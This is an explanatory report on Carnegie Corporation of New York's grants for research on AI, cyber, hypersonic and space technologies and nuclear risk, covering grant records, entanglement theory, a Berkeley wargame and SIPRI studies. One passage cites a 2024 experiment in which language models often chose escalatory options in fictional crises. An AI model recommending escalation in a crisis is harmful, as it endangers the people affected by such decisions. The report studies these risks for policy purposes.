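# Carnegie Corporation of New York's grants on AI, emerging technology and nuclear stability

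## What does Carnegie Corporation fund on technology and nuclear risk, and what do its records show?

Carnegie Corporation of New York is a private grantmaking foundation that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie established in 1911 to spread knowledge and understanding. Its grants today go largely to education, democracy and international peace. It held $4.54 billion in assets in September 2024, according to ProPublica's *Carnegie Corporation Of New York*, a compilation of the foundation's tax filings. Its international work includes grants on nuclear weapons, and since 2015 this has included open competitions for research on whether newer technologies (cyber operations, hypersonic missiles, satellites, better sensors and, increasingly, AI) make nuclear war more likely.

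### The foundation and its nuclear programme

Carnegie Corporation of New York's nuclear programme dates from the early 1980s. David Hamburg became the foundation's president in 1982, and the foundation counts its nuclear grants from 1983. By January 2026 it had made over 620 of them, worth about $180 million, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). Much of this money has little to do with new technology. The package announced that month included $320,000 for a fellowship that brings young professionals into the field, $300,000 for workshops that train journalists to cover nuclear issues, and $350,000 for Track II dialogues (unofficial security talks) between experts from the United States and Russia.

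The foundation describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) used the phrase "largest remaining", which reflects a decline the foundation noted in its 2024–25 annual report, that fewer foundations now support work on international security. It responded by assembling a group of private funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported the group's opening pledge.

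Carnegie Corporation is easily confused with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a separate organisation that Andrew Carnegie also founded. The Endowment is a Washington think tank that receives grants from the Corporation. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Carnegie Corporation of New York* (2026), a table built from the foundation's tax returns, lists 52 payments to the Endowment between fiscal years 2018 and 2025, worth $16.7 million. Only three recipients got more. Some of those payments supported work on the Middle East and Russia, so the total does not show how much the Endowment received for nuclear research. The Endowment also won grants in the first two technology competitions, so "Carnegie" alone in a paper on nuclear risk could mean the funder or the author.

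### Four terms and one crisis

An invented crisis can explain the terms these grants share. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting over an island with non-nuclear weapons. State A has satellites that detect missile launches, which would warn it of a nuclear attack and also help it defend its ships against non-nuclear missiles. B jams the satellites to win the battle at sea. A's leaders can no longer tell whether nuclear missiles are coming, and they know that an enemy planning a nuclear first strike would begin by disabling its satellites. As a precaution, A moves its nuclear missiles out of their bases. B's leaders see the missiles moving and wonder whether A is about to fire.

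The satellites belong to A's *nuclear command and control*, the people, sensors, computers and communication links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Because the same satellites also serve the conventional battle, there is *entanglement* between A's nuclear and non-nuclear systems, meaning that an attack on one may damage or appear to threaten the other. B's jamming caused *inadvertent escalation*, because B did not expect A to treat it as a step towards nuclear war. The two states are losing *strategic stability*, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons.

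The events in this story don't depend on how many warheads either side owns. In a question-and-answer article with its grantees, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) reported that researchers see new risks because technology is unsettling the assumptions on which nuclear security rests, even though the world's arsenal has fallen from a Cold War peak of 70,300 weapons to an estimated 12,241. A cyber operation could have the same effect as B's jamming, with less chance of anyone knowing who did it. A hypersonic missile flies fast and manoeuvres, so the defender has less time to respond and can't tell what the target is until late in the flight. AI might help A's officers make sense of the missing data, or it might give them a confident wrong answer.

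Carnegie Corporation of New York groups this work under "emerging technologies", and the list of technologies has changed. Its *New Technologies and the Nuclear Threat* (2015) listed cyber, hypersonic, high-precision conventional and anti-satellite weapons and missile defence as immediate worries, and autonomous weapons running on advanced AI as a concern for "a longer time horizon". The list was deliberately broad. Carl Robichaud, the programme officer who ran the first competition, said at the time that "no one knows which capabilities will emerge as risk multipliers". Ten years later the foundation described AI as already entering US nuclear weapons systems.

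### The funding rounds

Carnegie Corporation has completed three funding rounds on technology and nuclear risk. In each round, it chose a set of grants together from an open call for proposals. The table also includes the wider nuclear package of January 2026, which mixes technology projects with training, journalism and diplomacy.

| Round | Grants | Total | Stated theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 6 | $3 million | How technologies in areas such as cyberspace and hypersonic flight may add to nuclear risks |
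| September 2017 | 8 | $3.13 million | Challenges from cyber-warfare, AI, precision targeting, drones and hypersonic delivery |
| Autumn 2025 | 7 | $3.21 million | How developments in outer space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology affect nuclear risks |
| January 2026 (broader package) | 20 | $8.2 million | Preventing nuclear war and crisis escalation |

The first-round total is less certain than the totals for 2017 and 2025. *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants* (Ford, 2015) lists the first-round winners and gives a ceiling of $500,000 per grant over two years, but not the amount each received. Six grants at that ceiling make exactly $3 million, so either every winner received the maximum or the total is rounded. The 2017 and 2025 totals are sums of individual grant amounts that the foundation published. Of the twenty grants in the January 2026 package, the foundation itself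 selected twelve, worth about $5.2 million, and the other eight came from the Consortium's first call for proposals.

The three technology rounds total about $9.3 million for 21 grants, equal to roughly 5% of the money and a little over 3% of the grants in the foundation's long-run nuclear total of $180 million and 620 grants. The average technology grant was about $445,000, compared with $290,000 for the average nuclear grant. This overstates the difference because the foundation does not adjust the long-run total for inflation, so a grant from 1985 is counted at its 1985 value.

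The 5% is a floor. Carnegie Corporation also makes single grants on technology outside any technology round, and some are large:

- The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, has an award of $1.15 million for a project on nuclear command and control and AI, more than twice the size of any grant in the three rounds.
- Secure World Foundation (2025), a group that works on space security, announced a grant to bring nuclear, space-policy and commercial-space specialists together. The tax return has two lines for it, adding up to $630,000.
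- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) received at least $292,000 for a study of nuclear escalation and AI.
- The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, will get $400,000 from the January 2026 package to teach nuclear specialists about AI.

Adding these four raises the total to about $11.8 million and the share to between 6% and 7%. A complete count would be higher, but it would require deciding, grant by grant, what counts as technology. In January 2026, for example, the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground won $450,000 to build a simulation platform that uses AI to test ways out of a crisis, but the project doesn't study the dangers of AI itself.

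The 5% share also depends on the starting year. The technology rounds began 32 years after the foundation started counting nuclear grants, so the figure must understate technology's share of the programme's recent spending. A share for the years since 2015 would be more useful, but the foundation has not published a nuclear total for that period.

### How to read the records

Three public sources cover these grants, and each has gaps that another can fill.

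Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Grants Database* lists nearly 7,800 awards made since 2004 in every field the foundation supports. Each entry has a title stating the grant's purpose, the date, the duration and usually a paragraph of description, though entries from before about 2016 often lack the description. The description is the best evidence of what the foundation thought it was funding, but it is written in the future tense (the grantee "will" study, convene or recommend), so it is evidence of plans, not results. According to its introduction, the database also includes funding amounts, but press releases and tax returns are more reliable sources for those.

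Press releases add those amounts, the partner organisations, the theme of the round and some explanation of how the foundation chose the grants. The foundation issues them mainly for rounds and packages of grants. A single grant may get no announcement, or only one from the recipient.

The third source is Form 990-PF, the return that every private foundation in the United States files each year with the tax authority. Carnegie Corporation's return lists grants paid during the year separately from grants approved for future payment. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Return of Private Foundation* for the financial year ending 30 September 2024 shows $176.9 million of grants on the books and $148.9 million paid in cash. The $28 million gap roughly matches the increase in what the foundation owed its grantees, from $109.6 million to $138.4 million over the same year.

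A line in the "paid" list may thus be one year's instalment of a longer award. For example, Carnegie Corporation of New York's database page *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)* lists a 24-month award dated 12 September 2024. The foundation paid $292,000 in the following financial year. That could be all or part of the award, so the total is best given as "at least $292,000".

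In its autumn 2025 round, Carnegie funded the Arms Control Association, a membership organisation in Washington, for 24 months from 11 September 2025. The database entry describes the work as "a joint project mitigating the risks of AI integration into nuclear operations", with roundtables and tabletop simulations. The stated reason for the grant is that earlier research had focused on the dangers of AI in nuclear operations, but its recommendations had "remained vague". The entry does not name the project's other members, but the October press release identifies them as the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, and gives the award as $500,000. The tax return for the year to 30 September 2025 lists the $500,000 as approved for future payment, which makes sense for an award made 19 days before the year closed.

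The tax return alone could mislead a reader about the AI project's funding and partners. It has two further lines for the Arms Control Association, both for $425,000 in general support, one paid and one approved. Adding up everything under the organisation's name would give $1.35 million, of which the AI project is little more than a third. The list of partners also varies between sources. *Firebreaks*, the project's page on the website of the European Leadership Network, a partner, lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as the third member instead of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. A search for publications from this grant would need to cover all four names.

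### Where the records mislead

The most misleading detail in the records is the date on the announcement of the second technology round, Ford (2019), *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. The foundation's current website dates it 20 December 2019, but the grants are more than two years older. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments*, the database page for one of the eight winners, dates its award for work on hypersonic missiles to 7 September 2017, and SIPRI's award from the same round has the same date. An older copy of the announcement, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*, has identical text without the 2019 date, so the later date most likely came from a change to the website. A reader who used the 2019 date to judge the grants' results would wrongly conclude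 that anything the grantees published in 2018 or most of 2019 came before the money.

Smaller mismatches between the records are common. The database dates the Institute for Security and Technology's award to 11 December 2025, seven weeks before the foundation announced it, so the "January 2026" package includes at least one grant from 2025. The tax form for the year to September 2024 is labelled 2023, after the year in which the period begins, while OpenGrants labels the same return 2024. The OpenGrants table starts with the year to September 2018, so it can capture the 2015 and 2017 awards only through later instalments. It also matches many recipients by name, so King's College London appears as two organisations, one in "London" and one in "LONDON".

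Core support, which funds an organisation's general programme rather than a single project, is harder to deal with because cross-checking cannot resolve it. The recipient can spend the money on technology without the grant's title showing this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has received grants from Carnegie Corporation since at least 2004. NTI's page in the Carnegie Corporation database, *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, lists an award on 11 September 2025 titled "As a final grant for core support of NTI's nuclear program". A search of titles for "AI" or "technology" would miss this award, but according to its description, the programme will "analyze the convergence of AI and emerging technologies with nuclear security", alongside public engagement and new recommendations on arms control. The descriptions of the core and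 general grants of 2019, 2021 and 2023 do not mention AI.

The tax return lists the final grant as $1 million, approved for future payment. It also lists a $542,000 payment to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for core support, without the word "final". That payment is probably an instalment of the 2023 award and should not be added to the $1 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative will decide how much of the $1 million pays for work on AI, and none of the three sources gives an amount. The word "final" applies only to core support. A month after awarding the final grant, the foundation named the organisation as the University of Texas at Austin's partner in a $390,000 project on nuclear detonations in space.

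## What did the grants on cyber, missiles, sensors and space pay for, and what did they find?

Nineteen of the 21 grants in the three technology rounds, worth about $8.4 million of the $9.3 million total, were not mainly about AI. Several include AI as one technology among others, for example as a way to process sensor data in the search for submarines.

Georgia Tech's *Carnegie Corp. Awards $485,000 Grant to Nunn School to Study Nuclear Instability* (2015) shows that at least one winner in the 2015 round received less than the $500,000 ceiling, so the $3 million announced for the round is a rounded figure.

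Three publications in the table credit the foundation: *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) and *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues).

| Round | Grantee | Amount | Stated purpose, with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Carnegie Endowment | Up to $500,000 | How non-nuclear technology could lower the nuclear threshold. *Entanglement* |
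| 2015 | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and Harvard | Up to $500,000 | Disruptive technologies and US-Russian strategic stability |
| 2015 | Georgetown University | Up to $500,000 | Disruptive technologies, vulnerability and deterrence |
| 2015 | Georgia Tech | $485,000 | Command and coordination as a cyber conflict escalates |
| 2015 | King's College London | Up to $500,000 | Effect of missile defence on deterrence |
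| 2015 | RAND Corporation | Up to $500,000 | Slowing the spread of hypersonic missiles |
| 2017 | Australian National University | $450,000 | Sensing, data processing and AI in anti-submarine warfare |
| 2017 | Carnegie Endowment | $450,000 | US and Chinese cyber threats to nuclear command and control |
| 2017 | Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | $402,000 | Sensors, networks and what leaders know in a crisis. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* |
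| 2017 | Royal United Services Institute, Center for Nonproliferation Studies | $430,000 | Conventional precision strike by non-nuclear states |
| 2017 | University of California, Berkeley, with Sandia and Livermore laboratories | $500,000 | Low-yield and tailored nuclear weapons. *Evidence of the unthinkable* |
| 2017 | Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | $250,000 | Hypersonic missiles and nuclear stability |
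| 2017 | Atlantic Council | $250,000 | New technology and the balance of power |
| 2025 | Federation of American Scientists, British American Security Information Council (BASIC) | $500,000 | Threats to mobile launchers on land and at sea |
| 2025 | Foreign Policy Research Institute | $320,000 | Space security, with commercial operators |
| 2025 | Princeton University | $500,000 | Capabilities of key technologies |
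| 2025 | RAND, Atlantic Council | $500,000 | Technology as an alternative to more nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Rhode Island School of Design | $500,000 | Nuclear decisions and escalation in a crisis |
| 2025 | University of Texas at Austin, Nuclear Threat Initiative | $390,000 | Effects of nuclear detonations in space |

### How a conventional attack could look like a nuclear one

The Carnegie Endowment's 2015 project shares its main title with *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018), an article in *International Security* by James Acton, who co-directs the Endowment's nuclear programme. The article came out during the project's grant, which ran for 43 months from September 2015, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's database page *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. The preface to the companion volume, *Entanglement*, includes thanks to the foundation, which could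 be for either this grant or the core grant to the nuclear programme that the foundation began in 2016.

Acton applies the logic of the island crisis to real forces. US early-warning satellites also trigger defences against conventional missiles, so in a conventional war China might destroy some of the satellites to let its regional missiles get through.

Acton describes two ways this could lead to escalation. In the first, *misinterpreted warning*, US leaders wrongly conclude that China is preparing to use nuclear weapons. In the second, the *damage-limitation window*, they don't think a nuclear attack is imminent but worry that one could come later. US plans for nuclear war include attacking the enemy's nuclear forces and intercepting the missiles that survive, to limit the damage to the United States. Finding mobile missiles takes very good sensors and communications, so if the United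 States is losing satellites, its leaders may feel that they must act now or lose the option.

Acton later added a preface because he thought readers might take this to mean that such an operation would work. He believes it would almost certainly fail, but he argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give it up, partly because they may not understand how poor its chances are.

China and Russia fear that an attack could take away their ability to retaliate, an older problem called *crisis instability*. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give the example of Russia's early-warning radars, which also track objects in space and so could help Russia attack satellites. The United States might bomb the radars to protect its satellites, and Moscow could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

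The next step in these scenarios usually falls short of a nuclear launch. Russia might disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use to make the attacks stop. The United States might strike anti-satellite weapons deeper inside enemy territory than before. Each move gives the other side more reason to expect further escalation. The United States added to the danger in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, by threatening nuclear use in response to attacks on these warning and communication systems.

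For the companion volume, Russian and Chinese research teams tested the argument by anonymously interviewing officials, officers and analysts in their own countries. The Russian authors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, found that Russian strategists underestimate the danger because they assume that any nuclear escalation would be deliberate. They also described a safeguard. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles, but under standard procedures it would probably wait until its ground radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed by the enemy.

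Tong Zhao and Li Bin judged that the risks involving China were real and growing, but that Chinese policy made them somewhat less serious than many foreign experts think. Most Chinese experts fully trust their country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Yet some of them argued for destroying US early-warning satellites in a conventional war, which is Acton's main scenario. Zhao and Li found that China had mixed its nuclear and conventional forces for reasons other than protecting the conventional ones, but was discovering that the mixture had this benefit and had become reluctant to separate them. Anonymous interviews are hard for others to check, but they are useful here because the argument is about what each side would believe.

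### Is the entanglement argument right?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject the theory that these weapons make nuclear escalation more likely. They wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, which also won a grant in the 2017 round. They argue that the theory rests almost entirely on "use it or lose it", the idea that a state fearing the loss of its nuclear weapons will fire them first. They call this a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options, and they ask why starting a nuclear war would ever look like the least bad one. They add that states used or threatened to use dual-capable systems in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan without causing nuclear escalation.

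The logical objection is strong against crisis instability but weaker against Acton's two newer mechanisms, misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window. Acton and colleagues accept that the United States is unlikely, for now, to fear that China or Russia could disarm it, and they use these two mechanisms to explain why it might escalate anyway. Acton's scenarios also include alerts, threats and conventional strikes, so a leader needn't go straight from losing a satellite to launching nuclear weapons. But Kroenig and Massa are right that entanglement theorists explain the last step, from a frightening crisis to nuclear use, least.

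Decades without escalation are some evidence against the risk, especially against the broad claim that dual-capable weapons are dangerous in themselves. But none of the three cases was a large conventional war between nuclear great powers in which one side destroyed the other's warning satellites, so they are a weak test of that scenario.

New weapons could make the problem worse even if nobody aims them at nuclear forces. *For Better or For Worse* (Acton 2019), an essay from a workshop funded by the MacArthur Foundation, uses hypersonic gliders as an example. Ground radars would mostly miss these weapons, so early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed non-nuclear gliders, Russia's satellites would have a role in conventional war, perhaps for the first time, and the United States would have a reason to attack them.

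Acton and colleagues proposed modest remedies. They thought only unilateral steps were realistic, starting with making leaders aware that an attack on a satellite may have a conventional purpose. Their longer-term proposals include banning the testing and deployment of dedicated anti-satellite weapons, and requiring each side to notify the other before massing cruise-missile platforms within range of the other's strategic targets.

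### Cyber operations against nuclear command and control

Cyber operations are harder to interpret than missile strikes. A destroyed radar is plainly the result of an attack, but a defender who finds hostile code in a warning system may not be able to tell whether it is meant to collect intelligence or disable the system. Zhao and Li pointed out in Acton and colleagues' volume that this problem can start in peacetime. A state that wants to be able to disrupt an enemy's networks in a crisis has to keep probing them beforehand, and if the enemy detects the probing, it will enter the crisis already worried about its deterrent.

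The Endowment's second grant funded work on this problem between the United States and China, which lacked regular official talks on it. Carnegie Corporation of New York described a 45-month project, starting in September 2017, that would bring together officials and experts from those two countries, Britain and Israel to look for technical and policy ways to lower the risk. In 2019 Acton listed a norm against any cyber interference with nuclear command systems among the possible measures, but thought it would be very hard to define and implement. Because the purpose of the code is ambiguous, a ban that exempted spying would be hard to police, while one that included spying would require states to give up intelligence they value.

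Georgia Tech used its 2015 grant to study how US civilian and military organisations would respond to a large cyberattack. Its team planned scenario exercises, with particular attention to gaps between the organisations' responsibilities. The team treated poor coordination at home, as well as misreading the enemy, as a possible cause of escalation.

### The Berkeley wargame

Most of the entanglement research relies on reasoning and interviews because no war of the kind it describes has ever happened. The Berkeley team tried to produce data through its Project on Nuclear Gaming, which developed seminar, board and online games with specialists from Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, two US nuclear weapons laboratories. The team wanted to know whether *tailored* nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or produce a special effect such as an electromagnetic pulse, make nuclear use more likely.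 Supporters of such weapons argue that they make deterrence more credible, while critics worry that less destructive weapons are more tempting to use.

Reddie and Goldblum reported the results from the online game SIGNAL. Three players control invented countries on a map of hexagons and compete over five rounds to build infrastructure, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons and the third has only conventional ones. In each round, players first place tokens and face-down cards to signal what they might do, which lets them bluff. They then carry out some of those actions in random order, collect income and pay for their population.

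The experiment varied only the two nuclear players' arsenals. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroys six hexagons. In another 216 games they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy one hexagon, and pulse weapons, which disable the infrastructure on one. The 425 games produced 1,275 player records, 850 of them from nuclear-armed players. The researchers believed this was the largest wargaming dataset ever collected.

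They also ran a conventional survey with 208 respondents, who advised an imaginary leader through three scenarios: a rival's new military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. For both, they used a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the probability of nuclear use, x is 1 when tailored weapons are available and 0 when they are not, and b₁ measures the difference the weapons make. For the game, b₀ was 0.981 and b₁ was 0.021. Converting the published coefficients back into percentages makes the results easier to compare:

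| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | No |
| Game: any nuclear use, last round left out | 61% | 66% | No |
| Survey: recommends nuclear use | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: recommends high-yield use | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use is the top recommendation | 9% | 15% | No |

In the survey, tailored weapons roughly doubled the share of people who recommended nuclear use, and some respondents chose them in place of larger weapons. In the game, tailored weapons made almost no difference. One test left out the last round because players knew nobody could retaliate after it, but the difference was still too small to distinguish from chance.

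The game's margin of error is wide enough that tailored weapons could have cut the odds of nuclear use by a third or raised them by more than half, so the game does not show that the weapons are harmless. It does rule out an effect as large as the survey's, where the odds more than tripled. The article's text and table give different coefficients for the survey result, 1.136 and 1.316, but both are far outside the game's range. The article's separate analysis of nuclear use by individual players adds little, because its coefficients are identical to the game-level ones and its log-likelihood is exactly double, as one would expect if the analysis counted each game's outcome twice, once for each nuclear player.

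The survey and the game produced different results because survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and no opponent retaliated. The effect of tailored weapons was smaller at higher rankings of nuclear use, and it was not significant for respondents' first choice. This suggests that the weapons made people more willing to keep a nuclear option on the list, but not necessarily more willing to use one.

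The results also call for caution because the players were a convenience sample, drawn from a Berkeley laboratory and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers found that education, self-reported knowledge and work in national security made little difference to overall nuclear use, although high-yield use was more common in games with more national security workers. Very few players were over 50, and each played alone, whereas a real leader has advisers and a chain of command.

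A larger problem is that players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of the games even without tailored ones. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the result may not apply to leaders who are far more reluctant to use them.

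## What has it funded on AI and nuclear weapons, and what came of it?

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, ran the first project in the technology rounds entirely about AI. In 2017 it won $400,000 for 30 months of work on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules, and autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. Carnegie Corporation has since paid SIPRI for a second study and funded other groups to propose safeguards, train specialists and hold talks.

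### SIPRI's workshops and reports

When it announced the grant, SIPRI said that Vincent Boulanin and Lora Saalman would study the military plans of all nine nuclear-armed states. The team held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, then a fourth workshop that compared the regions. The fourth took place at Carnegie Corporation and drew over 25 experts from 11 countries, according to *SIPRI Co-hosts Workshop in New York on the Impact of Emerging Technologies*, a notice from the EastWest Institute, which co-hosted it.

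SIPRI published a volume of essays on each region, starting with Europe and North America (SIPRI, 2019). *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) then brought together the project's findings. It profiles eight nuclear-armed states, including North Korea but not Israel. No North Koreans took part in the project, which matters because workshop participants repeatedly used North Korea as their example of a state that might adopt AI recklessly.

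The paper calls its assessment "informed speculation" because governments had published little about AI in their nuclear forces. It relies on official documents and expert opinion, which can show how a crisis might go wrong but not how likely that is.

### Where AI could enter nuclear forces

The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of their nuclear forces in the 1960s, partly to detect an attack sooner. False alarms followed. In 1979 a software simulation of a Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display at US command posts, and officers cancelled the alert after checking the raw satellite and radar data. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of five incoming US missiles was false because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five.

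In early warning, machine learning could combine data from many sensors and detect preparations for an attack, giving leaders more time. But it could also make false alarms harder to catch, because officers may stop questioning a system that is usually right (*automation bias*) and can't see how it reached its conclusion. Too little trust is also dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues cite the US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a case of operators wrongly discounting information from an automated system.

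Workshop participants disagreed about whether a modern Petrov incident could lead to war. One Russian expert said that such incidents "actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert check several systems before acting. Such checks are a good safeguard if the systems fail independently. If two warning systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days. That could rise to as often as once in 1,000 days if both learned from the same flawed data.

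Better sensing could also threaten the missile submarines that states expect to survive a first strike. The Australian National University won a grant in the same round to study this. Boulanin and colleagues found that naval experts were very sceptical that drones could make the open ocean transparent, because water muffles and distorts the signals. The experts thought it more plausible that drones could watch the narrow passages that submarines use to reach their patrol areas. That would worry China, France, India and Britain most, as they have few missile submarines.

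The team expected little change in command and control in the near term, because these systems are already highly automated and machine learning is too unpredictable to trust with them. AI could still help in a crisis by protecting networks from hackers, or by keeping drones in the air to relay messages when satellites fail.

A state afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike might automate retaliation. The Soviet Union partly did this in 1985 with a system called Perimetr, or the Dead Hand. It worked only if officers had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff had been lost. It then passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Perimetr was reportedly also meant to calm leaders, who would have less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. The United States built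 no equivalent because a malfunction could be catastrophic. No treaty forbids a fully automatic version.

Autonomous delivery systems involve a similar trade-off. A state that expects some of its weapons to survive an attack has less reason to use them first, and leaders can recall a drone bomber but not most missiles. But a drone out of contact with its operators could malfunction or be hacked. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres, which has to operate autonomously because nobody can steer it remotely in deep water.

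AI could also improve conventional *counterforce*, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons. Better missile guidance and cyber operations would deepen the entanglement that Acton described. The same technology could also protect nuclear forces from those attacks. The team concluded that AI might stabilize a rivalry if it helps the weaker state protect its forces, and destabilize it if it helps the stronger state threaten them. A threatened state might build more nuclear weapons, put them on higher alert or abandon a promise not to use them first. It might do so before its rival's technology works, because outsiders can't inspect software from a distance or count it as they count missiles.

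One workshop participant's scenario shows how this could turn into a crisis. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, and the United States sees this and does the same. The object is in fact a surveillance drone; a US ally has lost control of it and has not told Washington.

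Some evidence suggests that drones can have the opposite effect. China seized a US underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it about a week later, without serious damage to relations. Seizing a crewed submarine would have been far more dangerous. The participants also doubted that a misread drone would cause nuclear war by itself, and Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone doing so. They thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much.

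### What SIPRI recommended

Boulanin and colleagues proposed four kinds of measure:

- Governments and experts should develop a shared, realistic understanding of the risks.
- States should publish their military AI strategies and explain how AI fits into their nuclear plans.
- Rival states should work together on common problems, such as how to test whether AI is safe.
- Nuclear-armed states should agree limits on AI in nuclear forces, possibly including a ban on fully automated command and control.

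The fourth proposal has the most practical ideas. States would test new systems thoroughly, use more than one type of sensor with different algorithms, and have trained people verify any warning. A ban on full automation would be clear but hard to verify, because inspectors would have to read the code of a rival's nuclear command system. The authors suggested doing without inspections, as the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons does.

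SIPRI (2025) reported that by June 2025 just over half of the nuclear-armed states had said they intended to keep humans in control of nuclear use. These statements of intent leave open how much of the information those humans receive will come from AI.

Wider arms control has deteriorated, and the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which launches a project at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear or AI questions. The Chinese and US presidents held a summit on AI in September 2026, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) offers recommendations for the planned follow-up talks.

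### How AI in conventional forces could lead to nuclear use

Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded SIPRI a second grant in September 2024. It concerns military uses of AI beyond nuclear launches, which a promise to keep humans in control of those launches would not cover. The grant is meant to produce a "menu of measures" that states could adapt to different uses of AI. The foundation has paid at least $292,000.

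The June 2025 paper, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, credits the foundation and describes two paths to escalation. One runs through *decision-support systems*, software that organises battlefield data, predicts events or recommends actions. The island crisis between states A and B can show how it might work:

1. A's software combines satellite images, radar data and intercepted messages, and wrongly concludes that B is preparing a nuclear attack.
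2. An officer with little time and no view of the software's reasoning accepts the conclusion.
3. The warning passes up the chain of command, and A's leader receives it with the original doubts missing.
4. A's leader makes the decision personally, but on the basis of a false picture.

The software is most likely to fail at judging intentions. It can predict where a missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it has no comparable laws for judging whether an enemy is bluffing. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which language models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises, though this is better evidence about the models of that time than about the systems that armed forces use now.

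The error is more dangerous in some states than in others. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, so their leaders would have the least time to discover the error. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which slows any response. Requiring several people to authorise nuclear use would also help, but the United States, Russia and France each leave the decision to one leader.

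The other path is counterforce, and it can begin even if the software works perfectly. A uses AI to make its conventional forces better at finding and hitting B's mobile missiles. B then fears losing its ability to retaliate, which makes a crisis less stable. A may also become bolder because it expects an attack to succeed. Chernavskikh and Palayer think that the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably survive for now, so the danger is greatest for states with small arsenals, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

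The war in Ukraine is a partial test of the theory. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, so Boulanin and colleagues were too cautious in 2020 when they expected recent advances to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, as the theory would predict, but Russia did not answer the strikes with nuclear weapons. Ukraine could not have destroyed Russia's ability to retaliate, so the case is weak evidence of what a state with a small arsenal would do.

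AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical of this whole field and names Carnegie Corporation among the funders of research on "AI's proclivities for nuclear war". The phrase fits experiments in which language models play national leaders, but it poorly describes SIPRI's work, which is mainly about people making bad decisions with the help of machines.

Chernavskikh and Palayer briefly propose better training for users, independent sources for cross-checking, military hotlines and advance notification. They wanted to develop these proposals through detailed scenarios. SIPRI followed the paper with a workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 September, also funded by Carnegie Corporation, where experts and diplomats from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states worked through three scenarios. SIPRI said it would use the results in a forthcoming publication.

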